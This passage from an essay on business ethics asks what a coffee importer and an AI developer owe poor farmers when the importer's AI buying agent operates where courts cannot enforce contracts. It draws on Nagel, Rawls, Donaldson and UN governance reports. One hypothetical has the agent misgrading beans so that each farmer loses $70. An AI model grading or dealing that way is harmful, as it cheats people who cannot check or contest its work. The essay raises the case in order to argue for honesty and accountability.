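Nagel's view supports the first answer, but in this country whether the importer even keeps an agreement depends on its goodwill. Suppose the agent grades beans from photographs and wrongly marks a fifth of each crop as second-rate, worth $2.00 instead of $2.70. Each farmer loses $70, and the importer saves $140,000. No farmer will spend years in court or sue in Hamburg over $70. Nagel's argument doesn't permit cheating, but a defense of hard bargaining has to assume that someone can catch cheating.

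Monists, who apply the same basic principles to people and institutions, are the most likely to choose the second answer. This answer could work against the farmers, because some of their neighbors may grow only maize and be even poorer. The importer might then do more good by giving those neighbors the $500,000 and still paying $2.70 for coffee. He would also have to compare these families with everyone else he could help, which no coffee importer is equipped to do. The answer makes more sense in an emergency, such as a drought that ruins the crop, when he knows who is in trouble and can advance them money. Nagel's duty of rescue might require this anyway.

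Business ethicists have mostly favored some version of the third answer, alongside duties not to do harm. Richard De George, in *Competing with Integrity in International Business* (1993), wanted multinational firms to cooperate with local governments in developing and enforcing just background institutions. Rawls held that well-ordered countries have a duty to help "burdened" societies until these can maintain decent institutions. Nien-hê Hsieh argued in 2004 that this duty can sometimes fall on firms, and in 2009 he based a responsibility to promote such institutions on the ordinary duty not to cause harm. The grading example helps explain how such a modest principle could support such a demanding responsibility. A firm that works where nobody can check it will probably harm people at some point, whether or not it means to.

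A cooperative would also keep helping the farmers after the importer left. If selling together let them hold out for $3.00, they would gain $300,000 a year. But the importer would pay that $300,000, on top of the $100,000 he gave to set up the cooperative, so he has a motive to fund a weak one, or an arbitrator who depends on him for a salary. The farmers should choose who runs the cooperative, and several buyers should share the cost.

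The fourth answer looks the fairest, but nobody knows what price just institutions would produce. The $3.20 figure assumes better credit and more competition. A just state might instead leave the price at $2.70 and support poor farmers out of taxes, as Rawls's transfer branch would. An importer who pays $3.20 could lose customers to a rival who pays $2.70, and then the farmers would lose their better buyer.

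The rules for carrying out a sale are much easier to guess. Almost any decent legal system would require a buyer to weigh and grade honestly, pay on time, and refrain from threats and lies. So the importer doesn't need a theory of just prices to carry out a sale as just institutions would require. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) similarly state that a company's responsibility to respect basic rights doesn't depend on whether the local state can or will protect them.

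So the importer should probably treat the farmers as a working court would require, contribute to the cooperative, and help in emergencies. He could make the first commitment credible by depositing $140,000 with a bank and letting an independent arbitrator pay farmers out of it. Within those limits he may still bargain, though he should be less confident than a buyer at home that the price is fair. This is somewhat more than someone who agrees with Nagel would ask of him, and far less than a cosmopolitan would.

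The developer's choices matter more here than in the lease case, because local law gives the agent few rules to obey and none that a farmer could enforce. The developer can build the agent to be just as honest with people who can't sue. The agent could also tell farmers that it is an AI and whom it buys for, leave them a record of the terms in their own language, and name a person in Hamburg who will hear complaints.

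### Who could write the missing rules

An AI statute alone would do little for the farmers, because a court too slow to enforce a coffee contract is also too slow to enforce the statute. International rules could bind the importer in its home country, but many countries have had little say in them. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, examined seven international AI governance initiatives from outside the UN. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of them, and that only seven countries belonged to all.

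The UN has begun to give those countries a place to speak. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue among governments, and scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026. The panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it, the dialogue is a forum for discussion, and neither can make rules that bind importers or developers.

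Nagel ends his article by speculating that global justice will probably come through unjust concentrations of power. On his account, powerful states will first create global authorities that serve their own interests, which people can then contest and reform. An American developer whose defaults reach coffee farmers on another continent holds a small amount of such power, though it claims no political authority over the farmers, and they can't yet do much to contest that power.

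### The charge of imposing foreign values

If the developer fills the gap with its own rules, it may be imposing American values on people who never asked for them. Rawls gives this worry some support, because he thought that respecting other peoples includes respecting their economic decisions, even when those peoples are decent but not liberal. Nagel, unlike Rawls, thinks liberal states have no obligation of principle to tolerate illiberal ones, though he sees practical reasons for them not to impose their own idea of justice everywhere.

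Whether a rule imposes on people depends largely on whose conduct it restricts. A rule that forbids the importer's agent to lie about the weight of the beans restricts only the importer, so it hardly seems to impose anything on the farmers. A country without an AI law has not expressed a preference for deceptive agents either, since its legislature may never have considered the question.

The charge is much stronger when a rule governs how the farmers live. Suppose the developer forbids its agents to buy from any farm where children work, and the agent rejects 600 families whose children help with the harvest after school. At $2.70 a kilo, each family loses $1,350 a year, and the children may end up in worse jobs. Thomas Donaldson proposed a useful test in *Values in Tension* (1996). When a country accepts a practice that people at home would reject, and does so because it is poorer, managers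 should ask whether people at home would accept the practice if they were equally poor. Light work at harvest time probably passes, but work that keeps children out of school or endangers them does not.

When custom explains the difference, Donaldson would let a firm follow the local practice only if the firm can't do business successfully without it and it violates no core human value. Haggling that opens with an absurdly low offer is an easy case, because everyone in the market knows what the offer means. An agent trained to treat such an offer as bad faith might walk away from farmers who were ready to sell. Gifts to a village elder who decides which families may sell are a harder case, because they may be a courtesy or a bribe, and a developer in San Francisco can't easily tell which. The developer could ask the farmers' cooperative, as long as the families the elder has shut out also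 get a say.
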